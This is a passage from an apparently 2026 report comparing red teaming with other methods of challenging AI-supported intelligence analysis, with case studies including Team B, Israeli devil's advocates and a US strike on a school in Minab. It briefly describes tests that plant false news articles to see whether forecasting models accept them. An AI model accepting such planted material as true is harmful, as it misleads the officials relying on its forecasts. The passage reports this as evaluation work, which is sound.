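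The examiner can also plant some of the harder errors. Removing an important document from the file tests whether the red team notices that evidence is missing, and adding a forged one tests whether it detects deception. Old cases with known answers are convenient, but the red team may already know the answers.

Measuring a red team's hit rate precisely takes many planted errors. A team that finds 30 of 50 has a hit rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the 50 are divided equally among five kinds of error, the margin for each kind is around 30 points. An AI challenger has an advantage here because it can review hundreds of papers in separate conversations. A human team would get tired and would soon start looking for the kinds of error the examiner tends to plant.

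Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A second method avoids this problem by having two teams separately review the same real paper. Suppose one team finds 12 real flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests it catches 60% of flaws. The paper would then have about 12/0.6, or 20, flaws. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undetected. If the teams share blind spots, more flaws remain than this estimate suggests, because it leaves out flaws that neither team could see.

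A blinded comparison tests whether the review makes papers better. The office chooses at random which papers go to the red team and which go back to their authors for the same number of hours. Graders then assess the final versions without knowing which papers the red team reviewed. Without the second group, the office might credit the red team with improvements that the authors would have made by rereading their own drafts.

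Janssen proposes judging a red-team trial run on a live decision by whether the findings changed the plan's scope, controls, timing or conditions. Such changes would show that people listened to the red team. But a persuasive false alarm can also delay a good plan, so the graders also need to judge whether each change was right.

For forecasts, the office can record the probability before and after the review and compare the Brier scores once the outcomes are known. But a red team that knows nothing about the twenty coalition governments could still improve some scores by moving every forecast halfway to 50%. The overconfident forecaster's score would improve from 0.25 to 0.21, while the careful forecaster's would worsen from 0.17 to 0.19. The office should therefore compare its red team with a simple mechanical correction. If the team can't beat that correction, its reading of the evidence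 isn't improving the scores.

Some experiments with AI already include parts of these designs. Rahman and colleagues recorded people's judgments of COVID-19 claims before and after an AI debate, and knew the right answers. Lu and Zhang planted false articles to test whether a forecasting model would treat them as true, as did Sarfati and colleagues. The same material could also test a red team with little extra work. An examiner would give the team the resulting forecasts and their sources, mixed with forecasts based only on genuine articles, and count how many false articles it found and how many genuine ones it rejected.

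## How red teaming compares with other methods of challenge

A red team is worth its cost only if it finds errors that a cheaper method would miss. Organisations have at least eight other ways to challenge an analysis. Most are procedures that anyone can carry out, including the original analysts, and a red team can also use most of them.

The port blockade paper is useful for comparing the methods. It recommended sending frigates. It included an invented statement attributed to an admiral and an outdated figure for fuel imports, and it did not mention a drilling rig.

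### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Devil's advocacy takes only a few hours, but the advocate must be willing to be unpopular. The method is useful when a paper's conclusion is stronger than its evidence, as with the claim that the rival "will" blockade the port. It is less likely to reveal a missing explanation, because an advocate can attack the blockade theory without considering that a rig might explain the evidence.

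Dialectical inquiry is more demanding. A second group adopts assumptions opposite to the first group's, builds its own recommendation on them, and then debates the first group. If the first group assumed that the ships came because of the port, the second group would assume that they came for some other reason and would have to look for one.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking in a 1986 laboratory study. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were happier and more eager to keep working together. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, attributed the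 two methods' advantage to better use of members' individual abilities. Groups using either method significantly outperformed the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments on devil's advocacy found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk add in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry beat approaches in which people relied on expert advice without any conflict. That comparison is probably the most relevant here, since a minister who receives an AI-written paper is in much the same position as someone who receives an expert's advice.

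It is less clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than either devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants also liked it more, unlike those in earlier experiments. But these results may not apply to intelligence analysis, where the goal is an accurate assessment rather than a strong position in a game.

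Real disagreement seems to work better than an assigned critic. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and some had members who already disagreed about the decision. Existing disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference, which fits Nemeth's findings on sincere dissent. If two officials already disagree about an AI-supported paper, the office should start by having them debate it.

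### Team A and Team B

In a competing-teams exercise, two groups work on the same question and a reader compares their answers. The method needs two competent teams with equal access to the evidence, and a reader with time to judge between them. It works best when two explanations both have serious support. The best-known trial, in 1976, is usually cited as a cautionary example.

By the mid-1970s, critics such as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter were accusing American intelligence of underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. They had some grounds, since the agencies had underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that outsiders write a competing estimate. William Colby, then head of the CIA, resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved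 it in 1976.

The agencies' own analysts became Team A. Three outside panels received the same intelligence and worked on Soviet low-altitude air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Paul Wolfowitz, who later held the same post. The panel stated in its report that the organisers had picked people with a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies held.

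Pipes's team argued that the agencies counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The team believed the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. When the two sides met in November 1976, the experienced outsiders faced much younger agency analysts and by most accounts overwhelmed them. That year's official estimate was gloomier than earlier ones, though people still disagree about how much Team B caused the change. Newspapers reported the story before the end of the year.

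Later evidence went against much of the team's factual case. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that one might be in use anyway. By that reasoning, no observation could count against the suggestion. In 1983 the CIA reported that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' estimates since the mid-1970s had mostly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces, so the team was wrong to press for more alarming estimates on that question.

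Pipes defended the exercise in *Commentary* in 1986. He argued that the team's task was to explain Soviet aims and doctrine, not to count bombers, and that the team had correctly seen that Soviet generals were preparing to fight a nuclear war, not just deter one. Warsaw Pact plans that became public after the Cold War did include large nuclear strikes in Europe, but they don't show that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Pipes was therefore partly right about doctrine, but the team still overstated the threat.

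In a 1978 review of the episode, the Senate's intelligence committee accepted some of the criticisms of the official estimates but objected that the panel on objectives represented only one point of view. No team argued that the agencies were already too pessimistic. Readers learn little from a pessimistic conclusion by a team chosen for its pessimism, just as they learn little from an objection by a model instructed to object. The useful part was the specific criticism that analysts were projecting American thinking onto Soviet leaders, because anyone could check it against Soviet writings.

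If a ministry told one AI model to argue for a blockade and another to argue for a naval exercise, it would repeat the mistake of fixing both answers in advance.

American agencies still occasionally use the Team A/Team B format. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce examined 63 finished intelligence products for RAND. One of these, a CIA paper on a country's political future, set out a Team A and a Team B case. The RAND researchers liked that both cases were fully developed, but they could not tell whether the analysts really disagreed or were only doing an exercise. The CIA paper also gave no signs to watch for that would show which team was right.

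### Key assumptions check

The red team did a key assumptions check on the blockade paper when it listed and graded the four assumptions the paper relied on. A few people can do this kind of check in an afternoon. It works well for finding hidden assumptions and outdated knowledge, but it will miss an invented source unless someone also looks up the sources.

One CIA paper in RAND's sample was built around such a check. It named four assumptions behind a widely held judgment. For each assumption, the analysts weighed the evidence for and against it, noted what information was missing, and worked out what would follow if it were wrong. They also looked for signs that the assumption had once been right but no longer was. This last step is especially useful for catching outdated knowledge, and it could have led someone to the new fuel pipeline.

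In the same sample, a memo from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, relied on a crucial assumption that Artner and colleagues thought was open to challenge. They believed that checking the assumption would have improved the memo, but this is an informed opinion. They found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the errors they target.

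### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The red team used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to compare explanations for the patrol ships. This method has had more direct testing. It is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) after half a day of training or to work without ACH. Each analyst judged which of four invented tribes a captured man came from, using 12 pieces of information, such as the language he spoke. The analysts knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and how large each tribe was, so Bayes' rule gave the right answer. Dividing the third column of the table below by the second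 and rescaling to 100% gives the answer someone would reach by ignoring the tribes' sizes.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct chance | Chance if tribe size is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 35% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 34% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

If analysts ignore the base rates, the man seems as likely to be Acanda as Conda, when he is nearly six times as likely to be Conda. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has no step for considering base rates, and only 12% of the analysts using it took them into account, compared with 52% of those not using it.

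Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36%) correctly chose Conda, as did 8 of 24 in the other group (33%). With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. ACH had some good effects. More of its users identified all the relevant evidence (23 of 25, compared with 17 of 25), and 15 tested how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one in the other group. But only five of them followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table.

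The task supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of others. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, and they see no reason why a technique that fails on a tidy problem would help with a messy one. That argument is reasonable for weighing evidence, but it doesn't cover listing explanations, which is probably the most valuable step for a paper that omitted an explanation.

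*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate. But adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. The same steps would take seconds with several models' answers, although the models' correlated errors would limit the gain.

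Structured hypothesis testing has had mixed results in other studies. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which the method markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional background in intelligence.

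Coulthart reviewed research on 12 core techniques in the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* and found that conflict tended to improve analysis. The review also found that working face to face reduced creativity, which supports having people list explanations alone before they meet. Weighting the evidence seemed more valuable than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which goes against the main idea of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the findings on face-to-face work and weighting evidence.

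For AI-supported papers, ACH is good at exposing a conclusion that depends on one item, as the blockade conclusion did on the admiral's statement, but it handles copied reports badly. The six articles predicting the coalition's collapse would fill six rows of the table, even though five came from one agency story. Anyone using ACH on such a paper should merge the copies into one row and start from a base rate.

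### Premortem

A premortem takes about an hour, and the authors can do it themselves. It suits recommendations better than factual claims. A group that imagined the frigates had made things worse might well think of a rig under tow, but it would not discover that the admiral's statement was invented.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, a summary of research on the method, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

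This shows that a premortem changes confidence, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how likely the plan was to succeed. If a plan has a 70% chance of working, a group whose confidence drops from 90% to 70% improves its expected Brier score by 0.04, while a group that drops from 70% to 50% worsens its score by the same amount. The 2010 experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody knew how likely the lockdown plan was to succeed.

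A popular claim holds that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. This claim has the same weakness, because the research behind it examined the explanations people gave, and people can give more reasons without giving more correct ones. The 30% figure is even less informative when a language model runs the premortem, since a model can produce fifty reasons for any plan's failure.

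### Peer review against analytic standards

In a checklist review, a colleague compares a paper with a list of requirements, such as ODNI's standards for American intelligence analysis. This takes little effort, and many organisations already do it. It catches missing citations, vague probabilities and assumptions presented as facts. In the blockade paper, the colleague would reject the fuel figure at once because it had no source, but might accept the admiral's statement because it had one.

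A paper can meet every standard and still be wrong. Artner and colleagues note that ODNI and individual agencies regularly grade samples of finished products but do not try to assess whether the analysis was accurate. Hardly any of the products in RAND's sample consistently described the quality and reliability of their sources, which is the most important standard for an AI-supported paper.

The best documented review of an AI-written paper is RAND's review of its April 2026 report on forecasting artificial general intelligence. Language models wrote most of the text from outlines by Sarma and colleagues, who then went through dozens of rounds of review and correction. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, papers that did not exist, outdated facts, and claims that were more confident than their sources. At the end, each co-author separately checked every reference.

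That is a lot of checking for one report. It shows that careful readers can find such errors, but not how many they missed. The reviewers had also directed the drafting, so they were not independent of it. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they knew the models might share blind spots, which are hard to find by rereading the drafts.

### Wargaming

A serious wargame takes days, a dozen or more players, and an umpire who knows the subject. It is useful for testing plans that ignore how an opponent will react. For example, sending frigates to the rig looks less sensible once someone playing the rival sees them approaching. A wargame is a poor way to check facts because the players usually accept their briefing.

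A 2002 study by Kesten Green came close to testing whether playing out a conflict helps people predict it. Participants read about six real conflicts and forecast what the parties decided. Unaided participants got 28% of 207 forecasts right, and game theorists got 37% of 99. When participants acted out the roles, 64% of 158 forecasts were right.

This large difference concerns real outcomes rather than ratings or confidence. But short role-plays are much simpler than military wargames, and participants chose from a list of possible decisions. If the list for the port had contained only a blockade and an exercise, neither people nor AI models playing the roles could have chosen the rig.

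### Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

A forecasting tournament scores many forecasters on the same questions. In a prediction market, the price of a bet serves as a probability. Both methods need questions with clear outcomes and enough informed participants. They are useful when the problem is badly calibrated probabilities, and unlike the other methods, they measure accuracy directly.

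Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared forecasts in American intelligence reports with those from the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market. Because the reports seldom gave numbers, analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was considerably more accurate. Some of the gap may come from analysts misjudging what the writers meant, but policymakers could misread the reports in the same way.

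Tournaments can also test other methods. The US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored one from 2011 to 2015 in which researchers randomly assigned forecasters to training. About an hour of instruction in base rates, probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6–11% over the four years. This is a modest gain for very little time, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for ACH.

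If the ministry had found a market where traders put the chance of a blockade by the end of November at 10%, it would have had good reason to doubt a paper that said one "will" happen. But it could not have learned from the price that the admiral's statement was invented, or what the ships were doing. A ministry also cannot put a secret plan on a public market. As AI systems make more of the forecasts in tournaments, a crowd's agreement with an AI-written paper becomes weaker evidence, because some of the crowd may be using similar models.

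### The dispute over structured techniques

ACH, key assumptions checks, premortems and similar procedures are known as structured analytic techniques. American intelligence agencies used them much more after misjudging Iraq's weapons programs. Richards Heuer, who developed ACH at the CIA, and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard textbook with him, defend the techniques by appealing to "face validity", the idea that it is reasonable to use a technique if it is designed to deal with a proven problem in human thinking and appears to do so. They also value techniques that lay out an analyst's reasoning so that colleagues can see where they disagree.

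Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock criticized this position in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). Besides the lack of testing, they raised two main objections. The first is that biases come in opposite pairs. A technique that reduces overconfidence can produce underconfidence, and an agency that never measures accuracy will not notice. Team B is arguably an example, since its members set out to correct a bias toward assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and ended up overestimating the threat.

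The second is that breaking a judgment into many small ones may add random error. Suppose an analyst scores 12 pieces of evidence against two hypotheses, and each score is typically off by half a point. The error in each total is about 0.5 × √12, or 1.7 points, and the error in the difference between the totals is about 2.4. A hypothesis that should lead by two points will then come out behind about one time in five. Judging the whole question at once is also noisy, so ACH could still be the better choice, but the complaint is that agencies adopted it without finding out whether it was.

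Developing scenarios may also make predictions less accurate, as it did in two experiments by Tetlock that Artner and colleagues cite. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to make predictions. Their reply is fair for a planning exercise, but not for a paper that gives each scenario a probability.

Other defenders accept that the gains in accuracy may be small. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the main benefit is reasoning that others can follow and defend, and that the discipline lowers the risk of a catastrophic misjudgment. A record of the reasoning also lets an organisation return to an assessment and learn from it. RAND's review gives this view some support. Of the 63 products, 18 showed signs of a structured technique, and these generally covered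 a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. However, the reviewers judged quality by reading the products, and analysts may tend to write scenarios about topics on which many outcomes are possible.

The argument from transparency also has a weakness. In the experiment with the four tribes, nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached conclusions that their tables did not support. Their tables did not show how they had decided, and a language model's written reasoning has the same problem. But a reader can at least see when a table does not support the conclusion, and ask about it.

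In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want to bring the two camps closer by combining structured techniques with forecasting methods. The combination would help settle the dispute if analysts recorded a probability before and after using a technique, because comparing those probabilities with outcomes would eventually show which techniques improve accuracy. For now, the critics have the better case on accuracy. The defenders' case on everything else is reasonable but has had little testing.

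### When AI does the work

AI can reduce the noise in an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), because a model can fill in the table many times for very little money, while a person will fill it in once. If the errors in each run are independent, averaging four tables halves the typical error, and the hypothesis that should lead by two points comes out behind only one time in 20. Averaging won't remove a mistake that the model makes in every run.

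The broadest test so far does not show whether structured techniques help models in general. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 988 cases from science, finance, computer operations and accident investigation, and removed the experts' conclusions. They asked 15 models for possible explanations, with and without a library of 12 structured techniques that included ACH, brainstorming and building a timeline. Another model compared the answers in pairs and turned the results into chess-style ratings.

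The techniques raised the rating of the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, by 88 points and lowered that of one of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, by nearly 60. The best and worst models were about 360 points apart without the techniques. Weaker models did not generally benefit more, since the correlation between a model's original rating and its gain was only −0.10. Some models dropped candidate explanations as they worked through the steps, which is a serious fault in a method meant to stop people from settling on one explanation too early.

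Without any techniques, three of the 15 models produced explanations that were rated higher than those taken from the experts' own documents, and the rest were rated lower. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to suggest what a paper left out, although the ratings measure how good a set of explanations looks rather than whether it contains the right one. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI judge overall, but agreed with it much less on biomedical cases.

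*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used ACH to combine answers from several models. A small model was trained to treat the others' answers as hypotheses, score the evidence for each, and challenge its own tentative conclusion. On a hard set of multiple-choice questions, the system scored 22.5 percentage points higher than one of the small models working alone, and 29.3 points higher than another. Much of this gain may not be due to ACH, because the training also rewarded right answers and the system could draw on several models' work. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, which was not true of the blockade paper.

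Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, apply ACH to forecasts from news articles. A model first writes a list of warning signs that would distinguish one outcome from another. It then rates how strongly each article shows each sign and how strongly each sign points to each outcome. The score of outcome *h* is

Score(*h*) = Σ *d*ⱼ × *A*ᵢⱼ × *I*ⱼₕ,

added up over all articles *i* and signs *j*. *A* is the first rating and *I* the second. The weight *d* is larger for signs that separate the outcomes well, so a fact that fits every explanation, like the eleven ships at the base, would count for almost nothing. That is an improvement on the usual ACH table. But the formula has no base rate, and it counts rewrites of one story as separate evidence unless someone removes them first.

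The full results are still to come. The paper also cites the tribes experiment as showing that ACH reduces bias when people apply it rigorously. However, Dhami and colleagues found mixed evidence on bias and warned that ACH may increase error.

Models have also served as devil's advocates and debaters, played wargames and entered forecasting tournaments. Analysts have built tools in which a language model runs a key assumptions check on a finished paper, but the fact that these tools work doesn't show that the check finds the right assumptions. The premortem experiments described above all used people, and their results may not carry over to a model, which has no confidence in the plan for a premortem to reduce.

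The table compares the methods for a short AI-supported paper. The ratings for cost and independence are rough and assume that people do most of the work.

| Method | Cost | Independence from the authors | Best target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Medium to high | High | Sources, assumptions and missing explanations | Mostly case histories, with few direct tests |
| Devil's advocacy | Low | Low to medium | Overconfident conclusions | Many experiments, mostly favourable, but few on intelligence |
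| Competing teams | High | High if nobody picks members for their views | Two well-supported explanations | Favourable experiments on dialectical inquiry; a poor record in 1976 |
| Key assumptions check | Low | Low | Hidden or outdated assumptions | Reviewers' opinions |
| ACH | Medium | Low | Conclusions that depend on one item | Small experiments with mixed results; mixed results with AI |
| Premortem | Low | Low | Risks in a recommendation | Lowers confidence; effect on accuracy unclear |
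| Peer review against standards | Low | Medium | Missing sources and unclear wording | Catches errors in AI drafts; share missed unknown |
| Wargame | High | Medium to high | An opponent's reactions | Role-playing improved forecasts in one set of experiments |
| Tournament or market | High to set up, low per question | High, less so if AI makes many of the forecasts | Wrong probabilities | Strongest for accuracy, but only on questions with clear outcomes |

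## Whether the challenge reaches the decision

A red team can find a serious flaw and still have no effect on the decision. Suppose it catches 60% of the wrong judgments in an office's papers, but decision-makers act on only half of its correct objections. It then prevents 30% of the errors. A weaker team that catches only 30% would prevent just as many if decision-makers acted on all of its correct objections.

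### What an objection needs

Micah Zenko, who also wrote the account of the al-Kibar red teams, set out six practices for red teams in the 2015 book *Red Team*. Four concern the organisation around the team more than the team's technique. The boss has to want the challenge and be willing to hear bad news and act on it. The team should stand far enough outside the organisation to be objective, but know it well enough to be useful. The organisation should red team only as much as it needs to, because constant challenge wears people out and they stop listening.

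An outside reviewer has no stake in the paper but may not get the files. An insider gets the files but is less independent, because they have to keep working with the authors. A senior sponsor eases both problems by getting the outsider access and protecting the insider.

Timing matters just as much. A team can report so early that the draft it reviewed will still change, or so late that its readers have already committed themselves. The last red team on bin Laden's compound had only 48 hours, but it finished while the president could still call off the raid.

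These conditions come from experience, mostly from cases whose outcomes the observer already knew. Observers looking back on a failure can easily point to the lack of a sponsor.

### Israel's devil's advocates before 7 October 2023

In principle, the unit that Israeli military intelligence set up after the 1973 war meets most of the conditions. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described it in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Experienced officers write papers arguing against the division's conclusions, and these go straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

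On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. American reporters found that officers had thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli army's inquiries, published in February 2025, concluded that officers had long assumed that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm.

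Less is publicly known about what the devil's advocates did. According to Israeli press reports, the unit's head sent warnings in the weeks before the attack to senior officers, who did not act on them. If so, the unit had independence, access and enough time, and failed because its readers were sure of their view. If the warnings were vague, or mainly about other fronts, the unit may have shared the assumption it was meant to challenge. A different director might have fixed the first problem, but fixing the second would have required different people in the unit.

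A permanent devil's advocate also has trouble warning readers, because they expect it to object to everything. The unit could reduce this problem by publishing its own probability each time, even when it agrees with the research division, so that a jump from 5% to 30% would stand out.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The senators' letter about the Chinese ship also mentioned the strike.

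The school had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note had no effect because nobody had connected the tool to the official database from which the military develops targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but none updated its entry.

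That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

The military had at least one more chance to catch the mistake. CNN's sources said that the target-development platform contained automatic warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. The Turkish news site Harici notes that only a senior officer could approve adding a target to a strike list. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

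American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, took this step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The analyst's 2019 note was right and came years early, but the analyst had no access to the people who would choose the targets. The automatic warnings reached the right people, apparently in time, but failed because those people wanted to move on. A better connection between the databases would have helped the note reach the people choosing targets, but perhaps would not have made the commanders act on the warnings.

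None of the accounts gives the number of targets that carried the same warning, which makes the bypass hard to interpret. If only a few did, the commanders ignored a specific alarm about the building. If nearly all did, the warning could not help officers tell the school from a missile store, and they had probably grown used to clicking past it. They should still have checked, but the remedy would then include better warnings, such as ones that rank targets by the age of the newest image and the distance to the nearest homes.

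*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Someone outside the targeting staff with a recent satellite image and a search engine could have raised doubts about the target within an hour, so a proper red team was hardly necessary.

### What part AI played in Minab

Most early accounts did not blame AI for the strike. In March, unnamed officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select well in advance. Albergotti thought a machine would have been less likely to miss the changes in the images. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for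 Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) grouped the strike with earlier American errors, including attacks in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021.

The emphasis shifted in September, when *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline overstates AI's role, since the review reportedly listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

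凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same month's American reporting, says that some Centcom staff expected Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude suggested the school, which was probably already on a list.

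People recorded the building as a military site, and people failed to correct the record, so AI did not create the error. But if staff believed that Maven would catch old data, having an AI system may have made them less careful. The accounts conflict on only one point. CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed warnings, while the September reports say that staff expected a warning from Maven. The warnings may have been in a different system, or different people may have seen them.

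The official findings could settle this. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold its report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found on 26 November that the report was still unpublished.

### What AI changes for the reviewer

Volume is the most obvious change. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If a reviewer needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent image and search for civilian uses, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A military that has spent years on its list has time for that. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and a small staff could not have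 checked those properly alongside its other work.

The time available for each decision shrinks too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. Speed helps the decision only if checking gets faster as well. When a model cuts the time to draft a paper from two days to ten minutes and the ministry makes its deadline two days earlier, the red team loses the time it used to have for its work.

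Polished prose makes the shortage harder to notice. A hurried human analyst tends to leave signs, such as a missing section or a clumsy paragraph, but a model's paper looks equally finished whether it rests on forty documents or one. Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, worries about a slower effect in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Edmondson argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make restraint and deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage seldom appears as an immediate error. If that is true, each of an office's papers could keep passing its checks while the analysts got worse at saying "we don't know".

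The record of where an analysis came from can be lost each time the analysis is handed over. *AI and Expertise*, another 2026 essay in the journal, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers hand over the work of observing the world and making sense of it to people who do it for them. An analyst who passes part of that work to a model adds another step, and the minister who receives the analysis may not know about it. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials learned just before the boarding that a model had done part of the work.

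Even without AI, the reader of a finished paper seldom sees the alternatives its authors considered or their doubts about their sources. A piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI could improve this, because a well-designed tool can record each step as the analyst works. A searchable log would help a red team, but a minister would benefit only if someone put the two or three doubts that matter on the paper's first page.

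### How decision-makers treat AI-supported analysis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a wrong answer, such as the chatbot's reading of the ship's cargo, or to skip a check because the machine has raised no alarm, as some Centcom staff reportedly did.

Senior officials say they are more cautious than that. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how British national security decision-makers respond to "AI-enriched intelligence", intelligence that comes partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. Their institute, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), did the work for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers ran interviews and focus groups,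 and put senior officials through a simulated scenario.

The decision-makers wanted strong assurance about a system's performance and security before relying on it. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes, and trusted it more when non-AI sources agreed with it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly.

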